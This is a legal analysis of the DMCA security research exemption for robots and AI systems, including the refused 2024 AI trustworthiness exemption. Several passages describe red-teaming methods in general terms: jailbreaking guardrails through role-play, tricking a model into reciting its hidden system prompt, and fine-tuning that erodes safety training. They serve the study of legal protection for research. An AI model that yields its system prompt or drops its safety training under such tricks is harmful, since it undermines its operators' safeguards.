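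That consent may not cover everything the robot depends on. If the leasing company runs the server that directs the whole fleet, the warehouse is not that server's operator and can't authorize anyone to test it. The lease might also forbid testing, which would expose the warehouse to a contract claim. An employee who tests the robot at night without permission would have neither acquired it nor received authorization.

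A robotaxi passenger is in a much weaker position. Paying for a ride does not give the passenger possession of the car, so it would be hard to argue that the passenger has acquired it. The passenger would need permission from the company that owns or operates the car. If that company also holds the copyright in the software, its permission is enough, and the exemption adds almost nothing. The exemption helps more when a supplier owns some of the software, such as the code in a sensor, because the taxi company can authorize the test without the supplier's agreement.

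The robotaxi company therefore largely controls who may examine the software of cars in service. Passengers can still record how a car drives, because that doesn't require bypassing a lock. Someone who buys a retired robotaxi at auction can rely on lawful acquisition, just as the buyer of a home robot can.

A hospital that owns a surgical robot can authorize tests without the maker's approval. Before 2018 the hospital's permission would not have helped, because the exemption's device list did not include surgical robots. Consent must come from someone with the authority to give it, and the surgeon who uses the robot every day may not have that authority. The exemption's requirement to avoid harm would also rule out a test that endangers a patient in surgery. A hospital that depends on the maker for repairs and training may still hesitate to consent.

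### What "solely" means for teachers, paid testers and rivals

The exemption uses the word "solely" twice, once to limit the reason for breaking the lock and once to limit the definition of good-faith research. Petitioners feared that the word ruled out publishing or teaching. The Acting Register explained in 2018 that it refers to the tester's purpose when breaking the lock, and that publishing and teaching normally follow from research. BSA and the election companies read the text the same way.

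The exemption therefore probably covers a professor who decrypts a robot's software to look for flaws and plans to use the results in a lecture. It is less certain to cover a professor who has students decrypt the robot just for practice. In 2015 the petitioners counted hands-on teaching as part of security research, but the regulation defines the research as testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw. Students who try to reproduce a known flaw could plausibly meet that definition, but those who only practice decryption probably would not.

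The petitioners tried again in 2021. They argued that few people would qualify if "solely" referred to motives, because hackers have many. HackerOne cited its survey of 3,150 people from more than 120 countries, whose reasons for hacking included the challenge, doing good and showing off. The U.S. Copyright Office said the petitioners had offered only speculation that the word was deterring protected research. The petitioners also pointed to Green's First Amendment lawsuit against section 1201. A federal district court had let part of the suit proceed in 2019 but refused him a preliminary injunction in July 2021, and the Register saw nothing in the case that required a change.

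The Register did not rule on each motive, so a tester who works for a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, has to rely on the exemption's text. The security research exemption does not prohibit commercial purposes, whereas another exemption in the same regulation requires libraries that preserve old games to act without "any purpose of direct or indirect commercial advantage." CCIPS gave searching for flaws to exploit them for "illicit financial gain" as an example of bad faith, and the Acting Register agreed. This suggests that ordinary payment for honest testing is acceptable.

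Testers in a maker's bounty program may not need the exemption for tests the maker has already permitted. But if the program covers only a robot's phone app and a tester decrypts the robot's motor controller, the maker's permission doesn't cover that test, and the tester has to meet the exemption's conditions. The tester's purpose is still to find a flaw, even if they hope for a reward. No court has confirmed this reading.

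A competitor has a more serious problem. If a rival robot maker decrypts the software partly to find flaws and partly to learn how the robot grasps fragile objects, it has two purposes and fails the condition on the plain text. A competitor can still meet the condition if its engineers look only for flaws. The robot's maker would want to see the rival's internal emails and what its engineers copied.

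This case also shows why the Office kept the word. Carmakers warned in 2018 that without the limits on purpose and use, the exemption would cover commercial activities with a weaker claim to fair use. The Acting Register agreed that removing those limits could weaken the connection to scholarship and research, although she accepted that the petitioners wanted only to do security research.

### Using the findings "primarily" for safety

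The last major condition is that testers use their findings primarily to promote security. Petitioners worried that a court might read "primarily" as "only," or might decide that telling people to stop using a device does not promote that device's security. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected both readings in 2018 and called the second one absurd. It also explained that testers are liable for other people's copyright infringement only under the ordinary rules on helping or encouraging infringers.

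In 2021 the petitioners cited Voatz, a voting technology company that they said had threatened to sue researchers after realizing that their findings would hurt its business. The Register still saw no need to change the text. Under her office's explanation, a warning to voters about an insecure voting app would meet the condition however much business the company lost. It is harder to say whether a tester who makes money from the maker's losses would meet it.

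In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report of serious flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if their price fell. The findings came from a small security firm, MedSec, which had not told St. Jude about them first. MedSec's pay depended partly on the success of the trade. The shares fell by about 5% that day.

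St. Jude denied the allegations and sued both firms, mainly over what it called false and misleading statements. University of Michigan researchers also questioned part of the evidence, saying the report's error messages did not prove that an attack had disabled a device. In January 2017, however, the FDA confirmed that attackers could use flaws in St. Jude's home transmitter to reach a patient's implant, then drain its battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a fix for the transmitter, and the FDA knew of no patients who had been harmed.

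That April the FDA sent Abbott, which had by then bought St. Jude, a warning letter partly about how the company had handled security risks. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for the pacemakers themselves, which affected about 465,000 devices in the United States.

The security research exemption could not have protected MedSec for any digital locks it broke before the report came out, because the twelve-month delay for medical devices still had about two months to run. But the case is a good test of the exemption's current wording, because another firm could do the same thing today with a home robot or a self-driving car.

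MedSec's defenders can argue that the findings did promote safety. The public learned of a real danger, the regulator confirmed it, and the company fixed it. MedSec said it had gone to investors because it did not trust St. Jude to act on a private report. The published report also left out the details an attacker would need. Since "primarily" does not mean "only," a tester should be able to earn money from work that makes patients safer. The exemption also does not require the tester to tell the maker first.

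Critics can reply that MedSec first used the findings to support a trade. The trade gave both firms a reason to make the flaws sound as frightening as possible, and patients heard about them before any fix was available. A frightened patient might refuse a device whose benefits far outweigh the risk of an attack. The FDA's later confirmation does not answer this objection, because the exemption depends on how testers use their findings as well as whether they are true.

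The text doesn't settle which use was primary, because publishing the report both warned the public and moved the share price. The later repairs would favor the tester if a court judged the primary use by its effects, but a payment tied to the fall in the share price would favor the maker if the court looked at the tester's aims. The maker's argument seems stronger, since the condition is about what the tester uses the information "to promote." But CCIPS's warning about "illicit" gain doesn't decide the case, because betting against a company based on one's own research is not in itself illegal.

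When the tester decided to profit could also matter. A tester who finds a flaw and only later thinks of selling the information has a good argument that they broke the lock "solely" for research, because that was their purpose at the time. The argument is weaker if the tester planned the trade from the start. The Acting Register protected plans to publish and teach because such activities "ordinarily are expected to follow from research," which would be difficult to say of short selling.

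## Security flaws and unsafe behavior: the AI research exemption refused in 2024

The security research exemption may not protect someone who tests a robot for dangers unrelated to hacking. EFF's 2015 proposal for vehicles would have covered research on "security or safety." The definition the Librarian adopted mentions only "a security flaw or vulnerability." The word "safety" comes later, in the condition about how testers use their findings. On the plain text, a tester must start by looking for a security flaw, even if the findings then make people safer in other ways.

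The regulation does not define "security flaw." Engineers usually use the term for a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. In 2015 the Register also counted ordinary malfunctions as security flaws.

### What might not count as a security flaw

If a visitor talks a home robot into leaving a pan of hot oil where a toddler can reach it, that looks like a security flaw, because an outsider has used the robot against its owner. It looks less like one if the owner gives the order. A tester can still argue that it is a security flaw, because a robot that obeys a dangerous order from its owner may also obey one from a guest, a child or a voice on television. That argument is good if the robot doesn't check who is speaking, but weaker if it reliably obeys only its owner.

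A vision system that fails to notice a crouching child is a harder case, because there is no attacker and the system may work as well as its developers could make it. The Register's 2015 explanation would cover a search for such failures if they count as malfunctions, but a maker could argue that every vision system misses something, so a known error rate is a limit of the product and not a flaw. Studying whether someone could deliberately hide a child from the robot is plainly security research. Ordinary misses may well hurt more children, but it is less certain that counting them qualifies.

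The Volkswagen emissions software is a harder case still, because it worked as its maker intended. In September 2015, weeks before the Librarian adopted the exemption, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found unusually high emissions by measuring the exhaust of moving cars, which does not require breaking a digital lock. But someone had to read the code to learn how the software distinguished a test from normal driving.

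Volkswagen's code can hardly be called a security flaw, because it let no intruder in and did not malfunction. A tester who decrypted the engine software to look for ordinary security flaws and found the cheating would still be protected, because "solely" refers to the tester's purpose when decrypting the software. A tester who went looking for the cheating might not be protected, even with good reason to suspect it.

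### The 2024 petition

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption covering trustworthiness research, which means testing an AI system for bias, harmful outputs and other bad behavior, whether or not that behavior is a security flaw.

The initial request was narrower. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases." According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he proposed no regulatory text, filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing.

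Other supporters took over the proposal and widened it. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, drafted an exemption for computer programs on any device "on which an AI system operates." HackerOne and the advocacy company OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover more than bias. A group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported the Council's draft but asked the Council to replace "alignment" with "trustworthiness," a broader and more common term. The final draft was largely a copy of the security research exemption, with testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs" in place of testing for security flaws.

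The supporters said they needed a separate exemption because the existing one might not protect their work, such as tests of whether a model would discriminate by race or produce sexual images of children. CCIPS, the Justice Department's computer crime section, agreed. In a letter quoted by NTIA, it said the existing exemption covered many kinds of research on the security and integrity of AI models but might not cover research "that falls outside of 'security' concerns." Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support.

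No AI developer was among the opponents. They were ACT, a trade group for app makers; two bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of film, music, video game and news groups. They made three main objections:

- The exemption was too broad. The disc-lock licensors feared it would reach any disc player or television with AI in it.
- Supporters had not identified the locks they needed to break. The opponents thought that the providers' terms of service were the real obstacle, and the rulemaking has no power over those.
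- It was too early. Legislators and agencies were still working out rules for AI, and the creative industries called the petition a "back-door mechanism to create new law."

### How the class shrank to online chatbots

The Register first narrowed the proposal to what the evidence covered. She accepted its broad purpose and saw no need to separate research on bias from research on other bad outputs. In one study in the record, researchers had tested models on thirteen forbidden subjects, from malware to financial advice, using nearly the same methods for each.

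She limited the rest of her analysis to programs that are part of generative AI systems that a provider runs on its own servers and offers over the internet, such as ChatGPT. The supporters had said that most AI systems are not generative, but they gave no examples of section 1201 hindering research on non-generative systems.

The U.S. Copyright Office observed that the proposed wording could cover phones, televisions and many other devices, but that neither the supporters' comments nor the research they cited discussed any of them. The supporters' complaints concerned accounts, usage limits and purchase restrictions, and nothing in the record showed that these would affect someone who had bought a device or ran a model on their own computer. In fact, some of the academics wrote in a paper that researchers preferred Meta's openly released models because they could download the weights and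 test them without risking an account.

The supporters' draft was also a problem because, like the security research exemption, it protected tests on other people's computers only if the owner or operator gave permission. The researchers wanted protection from providers that refused permission, and they would not need an exemption if a provider agreed to the testing.

The proceeding therefore left out robots from the start. Many robot models would probably have fallen outside the narrowed class even if they ran on a maker's server. The definition of generative AI in the record depended on producing "derived synthetic content," such as text or video. A model that outputs a sequence of arm movements does not obviously fit, although the same robot might use a language model to interpret its owner's requests. The Register said that the limit to generative AI did not affect the outcome, so nobody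 had reason to explore whether robot models fit the definition.

### Probably fair, but not blocked by section 1201

The Register sided with the researchers on copyright infringement and thought all four fair use factors would favor them if their work infringed at all. Their purpose was new, because they were testing how programs behave. The programs were mostly functional, the researchers copied little, and a paper about a chatbot's bias does not replace the chatbot.

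They lost on causation, because the Register was not persuaded that section 1201 was what held their research back. She gave two reasons.

Her first reason was that an exemption would not stop providers from suspending accounts, withdrawing models in the middle of a study or withholding data that researchers rely on. The academics had written in their own paper that "legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions." Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She suggested that other agencies or Congress might want to act.

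NTIA answered that section 1201 can still hinder research even if another obstacle does too. The Register had accepted a similar argument in 2021, when she agreed that researchers should not face heavy liability under section 1201 because of a minor breach of another law. By the same logic, a researcher might accept the risk of losing an account but not the risk of a copyright lawsuit. This answers the Register's first reason well, but it fails if section 1201 does not apply to the research at all. The refusal therefore depends mostly on her second reason, that the researchers were not circumventing anything.

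### Accounts, usage limits and guardrails

Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access to a work if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is one example. The supporters named three kinds of barrier, and the Register compared each with this definition.

A login system is an access control, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described logging in with valid passwords, either by opening new accounts after a ban or by borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission to use them. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management v. Berkshire* (2004), for example, the court reasoned that a company that entered a real password had not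 bypassed the access control. NTIA agreed, and warned that the opposite rule could mean that anyone who opens a new account after a suspension violates copyright law. The provider may still have a contract claim.

Providers often restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register found that such a limit requires users to refrain from doing something, not to apply any information. Users can get around the limit by waiting longer between requests, but this is closer to obeying it than to breaking it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. They can also send requests from different internet addresses. The Register doubted that this was circumvention either, and cited a case in which a court rejected a section 1201 claim over a block on traffic from certain internet providers because users could still reach the website through others.

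**Guardrails** are measures that discourage a model from producing harmful outputs. Some are separate programs that screen the user's request or the model's answer. Others are hidden instructions, often called a system prompt, that the provider adds to each conversation. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests.

The Register found that guardrails are probably not access controls. They let through an almost unlimited variety of ordinary requests, and users need no key or code to get an answer. They are also unreliable. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when no one was attacking them.

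The Register doubted that tricking guardrails would be circumvention, even if they were access controls. Researchers use deceptive wording, such as a role-play, to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. The system processes that request like any other, and nothing in the record showed that the wording disables or removes the guardrail. The academics also mentioned fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, because it can weaken earlier safety training. The Register was skeptical of this example too, since studies had found that harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect by accident.

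NTIA agreed about accounts and usage limits but thought that some tricks against guardrails count as circumvention. Its example was a model trained not to reveal its system prompt. Copyright may protect the prompt because somebody wrote it, and the training keeps users from reading it. In NTIA's view, a request that tricks the model into reciting the prompt is circumvention.

This example is stronger than the ones the Register discussed because it involves a work hidden behind a barrier. But the statute describes a barrier that people can pass by applying something with the owner's authority, such as a password. If no user is supposed to see the system prompt, there may be no authorized access for the guardrail to control. The Register did not address this point and said only that the deceptive requests described in the record were unlikely to be circumvention.

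### Weak evidence that anyone had stopped

The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had discouraged anyone. Supporters of the exemption cited a study in which researchers left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts to trick it led to account suspensions. But the researchers had not said they feared copyright law, and they had tested four other chatbots without reporting any trouble. Supporters also cited the case of an artist whom Midjourney banned twice while he was investigating whether its image generator copied films. He opened two more accounts and finished the work. Midjourney then banned those accounts too, but the record contained no threat to sue him under section 1201.

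NTIA gave more weight to researchers' own accounts. More than 350 people had signed an open letter saying that account suspensions and the threat of legal action discouraged independent testing, and the academics said that section 1201 was part of the problem. The Register replied that none of them had named a project that someone had dropped because of section 1201. She did not require evidence of threatening letters, but she thought their absence mattered when the legal claim looked so weak.

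Car and medical device researchers had also relied on testimony in 2015, but their fear of the law had an objective basis because decrypting a car's software is plainly circumvention. The law the AI researchers feared probably did not apply to them.

The Register thought an exemption could even do harm, because if the Librarian exempted some of this conduct, that might suggest that similar conduct outside the exemption was illegal. The Register also had significant reservations about NTIA's version, which would have dropped the requirements of lawful acquisition or permission. She worried that providers would bear the high cost of running large AI models for tests they had not agreed to, and might stop offering cheap or free access.

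The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the Register's recommendation, without the AI exemption. The refusal still gave researchers part of what they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to say openly if common methods did not violate section 1201, and Harley Geiger, who had testified for the Council, welcomed the answer in an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. He and his co-author wrote that researchers who face legal threats over such methods may now have grounds to call those threats bogus. But they warned that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. A court could also disagree with the Register's interpretation, whereas an exemption would have bound it.

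### The question about safety that stayed open

NTIA asked the Register to read the existing exemption more broadly if she would not recommend a new one. It suggested that a harmful output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability," because correcting it would improve the system's "security or safety."

The Register of Copyrights declined to broaden the security research exemption because nobody had petitioned to expand it, and she was not sure the evidence would have supported doing so. The exemption's permission requirement would also have made a broader reading useless to people testing online services.

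The Register did not rule that the existing exemption excludes unsafe behavior, so a tester can still argue that it covers research on a robot that obeys dangerous orders or overlooks a child. Such a tester has a better case than someone who studies biased text. HackerOne had told the Office that the exemption should already protect research on "the safety of AI systems or users of such systems," and a robot that burns someone is unsafe in the ordinary sense of the word. But the Register also said that the existing and proposed exemptions "cover distinct uses." A robot maker could quote that remark against a tester who broke a digital lock to study behavior instead of security.

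NTIA's proposed wording would have settled much of this. It defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments," and its definition of an AI system included hardware, so robots would easily fit. The exemption would have depended on whether the tester was looking for "harmful outputs," which most naturally includes dangerous movements. It might not have covered testing of Volkswagen's software, which used fixed rules to switch pollution controls. Most people wouldn't call that AI, although a lawyer could argue that the definition was loose enough to include it.

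### Robots with hosted models

A robot that sends its owner's requests to a model on the maker's servers resembles the services in the 2024 record. If a tester gives the robot a deceptive spoken order and the hosted model sends back a dangerous plan, the tester has used the robot in the ordinary way. The Register's reasoning about guardrails suggests that this is not circumvention, and it should not matter that the request was spoken and the robot responded by moving. The same reasoning covers deceptive speech to a robot with an onboard model, because speaking to the robot does not unlock its software.

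The comparison no longer holds when the tester attacks the link between robot and server. A chatbot user types a password supplied by the provider, but a robot often logs in by itself, using a digital key that the maker has hidden in encrypted storage. A tester who extracts that key and uses it from a laptop presents valid credentials to the server, which most district courts would not call circumvention. But to get the key, the tester had to break the robot's encryption, which is a separate act. The key alone is probably too short and mechanical for copyright to protect, but if the same encryption also covers the robot's control software, the tester has probably circumvented an access control.

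| Test on a robot the tester bought | Did the Register consider something similar in 2024? | Is it likely to be circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it deceptive spoken orders | Yes, as tricks against guardrails | No |
| Opening a new account after the maker closes the first | Yes | No |
| Spacing out requests to a hosted model to stay under a limit | Yes | No |
| Tricking it into reciting its hidden instructions | Yes, and NTIA disagreed with her | Disputed |
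| Extracting a login key from encrypted storage | No | Yes, if the encryption also protects copyrighted software |
| Decrypting an onboard model | No | Yes, if the files contain a copyrighted work |

### Robots with onboard models

Little of the 2024 reasoning helps someone who wants to decrypt an onboard model. The tester has the robot, so the maker cannot stop the work by closing an account. Encryption requires a key, so it fits the definition of an access control, and the statute names decryption as a form of circumvention. Section 1201 is therefore the obstacle, which it was not shown to be in the chatbot case.

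The tester therefore needs an exemption, and the one written for testing software is limited to security flaws. Someone who decrypts a model to see whether strangers can take control of the robot has a good claim to it, but someone who does so to see whether the robot is rougher with older people than with younger ones probably does not. The Register called this kind of trustworthiness research valuable but did not consider robots, and section 1201 clearly covers the encryption. If the maker leaves the model files unencrypted, neither tester needs an exemption to read them.

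How a tester gets around a robot's safeguards also matters. Persuading a robot to ignore its training against handling knives is like tricking a chatbot. Decrypting the model and retraining it to ignore that rule involves bypassing an access control, although the violation would be the decryption and probably not the retraining. A speed limit in the motor software is not an access control, because it restricts the machine's movement rather than access to a copyrighted work. But if the maker has encrypted that software, a tester has to get past the encryption to change the limit.

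### Are model weights copyrighted?

Section 1201 protects only locks on copyrighted works. In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office said that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright covers generative AI models. It also said that users of an online service may never gain access to the model, because other programs stand between them and it. The Office left both questions open, but the second does not arise for a model stored in the product itself, because a tester who decrypts the model's files has access to them.

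The case for copyright is that weights fit the statute's definition of a computer program. A robot can't choose its next movement without them, so they arguably work as instructions. The developers of the weights also made many creative choices about the training data, the model's design and the behavior to reward.

The argument against copyright in model weights is that no person chose the individual numbers. Training adjusts millions or billions of them automatically, so it is hard to name the human author that US copyright requires. Developers may express their choices in the training code, which copyright does protect, without becoming authors of the numbers it produces. For weights that come straight from training, the argument against copyright seems stronger than the argument for it, but no court has settled the matter.

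The answer affects testers in an unexpected way, because the exemption covers only computer programs:

- If weights have no copyright, a tester may decrypt a file that contains nothing else without violating section 1201. The Register applied this principle to vehicle data in 2024, noting that nobody needs an exemption to unlock purely factual data.
- If weights are a computer program, section 1201 applies, but so does the security research exemption.
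- If weights are some other kind of copyrighted work, such as a creative compilation of data, section 1201 applies and the exemption does not.

The last possibility is plausible and would be the worst for testers. The Office has kept databases out of the exemption since 2015, and the Register accepted in 2024 that the structure of a vehicle's database might be original enough for copyright. A maker could argue that a weights file is an organized collection of numbers, not a program. Since the same lock often covers ordinary code too, a cautious tester has to assume that section 1201 applies anyway.

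### What the vehicle data and repair exemptions add

Two other kinds of exemption can help people who want to study unsafe behavior, because neither requires them to look for a security flaw.

The more useful exemption for self-driving cars was new in 2024. MEMA, the equipment makers' association that had opposed the vehicle security proposal in 2015, asked for permission to break digital locks to reach the data a vehicle produces while driven. The law firm Finnegan summarizes the result as an exemption for "accessing, storing, and sharing operational data," including diagnostic data and telematics. It covers cars, boats, and commercial and agricultural vehicles. Carmakers objected that owners already had enough access and that the proposal raised privacy and safety concerns. MEMA accepted limits borrowed from the vehicle repair exemption. These limits exclude programs that come through a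 separate subscription and leave other laws in force.

MEMA described operational data as including the vehicle's performance and status, the driver's behavior and the surroundings. An owner whose car braked too late for a cyclist could plausibly use the exemption to recover a record of what the sensors detected and when the car responded, without having to call the late braking a security flaw. The exemption also covers people acting on an owner's behalf, so a university could analyze such records from many volunteers' cars. A company that charges for this work takes a greater risk, because the Register refused to say whether hired help might break the separate ban on selling circumvention services.

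The exemption allows access to obtain operational data, but not to study the driving model, so a tester may learn that a car reacted late without learning why. It does not cover records stored only on the manufacturer's servers. Had it existed earlier, it might have helped Volkswagen owners compare their cars' behavior on the road and in the test laboratory, but not search the code for the part that detected a test. It also does not apply to home robots, which are not vehicles in the ordinary sense.

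The repair exemptions cover more machines. Owners of consumer devices may break digital locks for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and vehicle owners may also do so for lawful modifications. If a home robot starts bumping into people after a fall, its owner can decrypt the software to find out why. But repair means returning a machine to its original specifications, and a robot that has failed to detect small children since it left the factory may already meet them. Volkswagen's cars also met their specifications, as Volkswagen understood them.

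Most industrial robots fall outside these repair exemptions. In 2024 the repair advocates Public Knowledge and iFixit requested an exemption for all commercial and industrial equipment, giving examples from four kinds of machine. The Register found that the machines, their users and their software licenses differed too much to treat as one class. She recommended an exemption only for retail-level commercial food preparation equipment. A restaurant could probably rely on it to diagnose a faulty robotic arm that works the fryer, but it would not cover the same arm on a factory assembly line.

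## A permission that expires every three years

These exemptions last three years. The current ones took effect on October 28, 2024, and run until October 2027. Breaking the same locks then becomes illegal again unless the Librarian adopts the exemption again. An exemption lapses if nobody petitions to renew it, even if nobody opposes it.

Expiry shouldn't make earlier work illegal, since section 1201 applies to the act of getting past a lock and the exemption covered that act when it happened. But a long study may require getting past new locks after the exemption expires. Suppose a university lab starts a five-year study of home robots in January 2027. The maker sends out an encrypted update every few months, and the lab has to decrypt each one to see whether it fixes the flaws in the last. The study would run past two expiry dates, in October 2027 and October 2030. The ban itself is permanent,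 so if the exemption lapsed on either date, the lab could keep analyzing the versions it had already decrypted but would need some other legal basis for decrypting the next update.

### How renewal works

In the early rounds, supporters of an exemption had to prove their whole case again every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office introduced a streamlined renewal procedure in the round that began in 2017, and that October it announced that it intended to recommend readopting every existing exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, 2017).

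Under the rules the U.S. Copyright Office published in June 2026 for the current round, anyone with personal knowledge of the need for an exemption can petition to renew it. The petitioner explains the need, usually in a paragraph or two, and signs a declaration that the relevant facts and law have not materially changed. The petition can only renew the existing text, so someone who wants broader wording files a second one. If the Office renews the existing exemption, it examines only the proposed addition.

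Renewal can be very easy. Michael Weinberg, who directs a law and policy center at New York University, petitioned in August 2026 to renew the exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* reports that nobody opposed the request and that the Office announced in October that it intended to grant it.

If an opponent shows "meaningful opposition," the Office treats the renewal request as a petition for a new exemption, and supporters have to prove their case again with fresh evidence. The old exemption stays in force until its expiry date. Meaningful opposition means evidence that the Office can no longer rely on the record from earlier rounds. The Office's examples are a change in case law, a new technology that affects access to the works, and a new business model that affects their market. Speculation is not enough,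 and neither is a complaint that some users may be breaking the exemption's conditions.

### The round now under way

On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. It had received 43 renewal petitions, up from 38 in 2023 and 32 in 2020. The security research exemption is among those it plans to recommend, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter article (Gayed, 2026). That exemption would last until October 2030 if the Librarian of Congress adopts the recommendation in a final rule.

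The Office also received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. It grouped these and the disputed medical repair exemption into ten classes. The first deadline for written comments is December 7, 2026, and the last is March 22, 2027. Hearings will follow in the spring. Each submission can be up to 25 pages per class.

Gayed describes six of the ten classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart televisions, two uses of video games, and a broad range of repairs. None of the six is specifically about AI systems or robots, although the repair class could help some robot owners. The notice discusses AI in connection with the renewal of the exemption for text and data mining. The Office told a publishers' association that this exemption already lets researchers at nonprofit universities break locks to compile training data. It does not cover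 tests of the finished machine.

New petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office may refuse late ones. If a tester buys a new kind of robot in 2027 and finds that the security research exemption does not cover a planned safety test, they would normally have to wait for the next round, whose exemptions should begin in October 2030.

### What the renewal petitions say about need

Two petitions to renew the security research exemption describe how researchers use it. Blaze and Bellovin point to the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants look for flaws in voting machines. The foundation that manages the event plans to keep holding it, "provided that the exemption is renewed."

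Specter emphasizes how other people use the findings. He cites a dataset that he and the lawyer Andrew Sellars compiled of consumer protection cases that grew out of flaws found by independent researchers. He also cites a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas on researchers' experiences of legal risk, as evidence that many still face threats.

Both petitions come from people who benefit from the exemption, and neither includes an estimate of how much research would stop without it. Petitioners don't have to provide one, since renewal requires only a minimal showing. The petitions are good evidence that researchers still rely on the exemption, but they would be weak support for it if a maker presented new evidence against it.

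### Medical device repair: upheld in September, reopened in October

The medical repair exemption shows how secure an exemption is against determined industry opposition. The Librarian adopted it in 2021, after independent repair companies asked for permission to break digital locks on hospital equipment. It covers the software that runs a medical device, along with related data files, but only for diagnosis, maintenance or repair.

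Two manufacturers' associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022 under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious," which roughly means that the agency ignored something important or reasoned badly. The district court dismissed the case in 2023. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024), the judge thought that the Library was part of Congress and so was not an "agency" that could be sued under the Act.

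The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision 2-1 on June 7, 2024, holding that exemption rules are subject to the Act "just like other copyright rules." AdvaMed welcomed the ruling for restoring accountability. In *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking* (2024), law professor Blake Reid also supported judicial review of the rulemaking.

Under the ruling, a robot maker can ask a court to strike down an exemption for testers, and AI researchers can challenge a refusal like the one they received in 2024. Either would have to show that the decision was unlawful or unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a different decision would have been better.

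The manufacturers' case then went back to the district court, which ruled for the Library in July 2025. The D.C. Circuit affirmed that decision on September 1, 2026. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), goes through all four fair use factors:

- **Purpose.** The manufacturers wrote the software to operate a device, and repairers use it to get a broken device working again. The court accepted the Librarian's view that this is a new purpose. Repairers charge for their labor and expertise, not for copies of the software.
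- **Nature of the work.** Both sides agreed that the software is functional.
- **Amount used.** Using the whole program can be fair if the purpose requires it.
- **Market harm.** The software comes with the machine, and one of the associations had itself told the Office that there was no independent market for imaging software. Losing repair business to a competitor is not a loss in the market for the software.

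The last point should help security researchers, who are even less likely than repairers to compete with the maker. But the judges stressed that "this is not a copyright infringement case." They decided the Librarian's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available, so a court hearing an infringement claim could reach a different result.

The manufacturers mainly argued that repairers also use separate servicing software, which manufacturers create for repair and license on its own. If so, the repairers would be using the software for its original purpose, and the manufacturers would be losing sales of it. The court rejected the argument because the manufacturers' associations had "made no such record" before the Office or the district court. At the hearing in May, the judges had suggested that it was too late to narrow the challenge in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Med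 Tech Groups' Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (2026).

Comments on the renewal petitions were due 27 days after the ruling. AdvaMed filed sworn declarations from device company executives in response. Gayed reports that the executives described servicing software and maintenance documents as distinct works that have their own locks and that makers license and sell separately from the device. Philips and a coalition of film, music and video game groups also opposed renewal.

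The Office concluded that this evidence "may cast uncertainty" on the existing record and sent the exemption through the full process. It did not find that repair infringes copyright or that the court was wrong. The court had asked whether the Librarian's earlier decisions were reasonable on the old evidence, while the Office was asking whether that evidence was still reliable, so they could both be right. The exemption had survived a lawsuit of more than four years, and within weeks the repair companies had to defend it again before the Office.

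The Librarian of Congress may well renew the exemption. Eight petitions asked for renewal, including one from the repair company Trimedx, which described a case where locks forced it to choose between expensive service from the manufacturer and leaving a device out of use. The FDA supported renewal in the previous round (Kerwin, 2024, *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption for repair*), though it did not support breaking locks to modify devices. If the Librarian refuses, the exemption will end in October 2027.

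Robot makers could try a similar argument by starting to sell researchers a licensed, decrypted copy of their control software, then claiming that independent decryption now takes sales from a real market. The argument would be weaker than AdvaMed's if the license let the maker veto publication, because the license would then be no substitute for independent research. But the Office lists new business models among the developments that can count as meaningful opposition, so researchers might still have to prove their case again.

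### The failed constitutional challenge

If the First Amendment protected this research from section 1201, an exemption's expiry would matter much less. Matthew Green, the computer scientist who helped win the 2015 exemption, and the engineer Andrew Huang argued in court that it does. They said people often have to break a lock to study or criticize what is behind it, so the ban restricts speech. They also argued that the triennial rulemaking forces speakers to ask for the government's permission in advance.

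The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Green v. Department of Justice* in August 2024. To have the whole provision struck down, Green and Huang had to show that the ban was unconstitutional in a substantial share of its applications, and the court held that they had not. It also held that the rulemaking is not a system for licensing speech.

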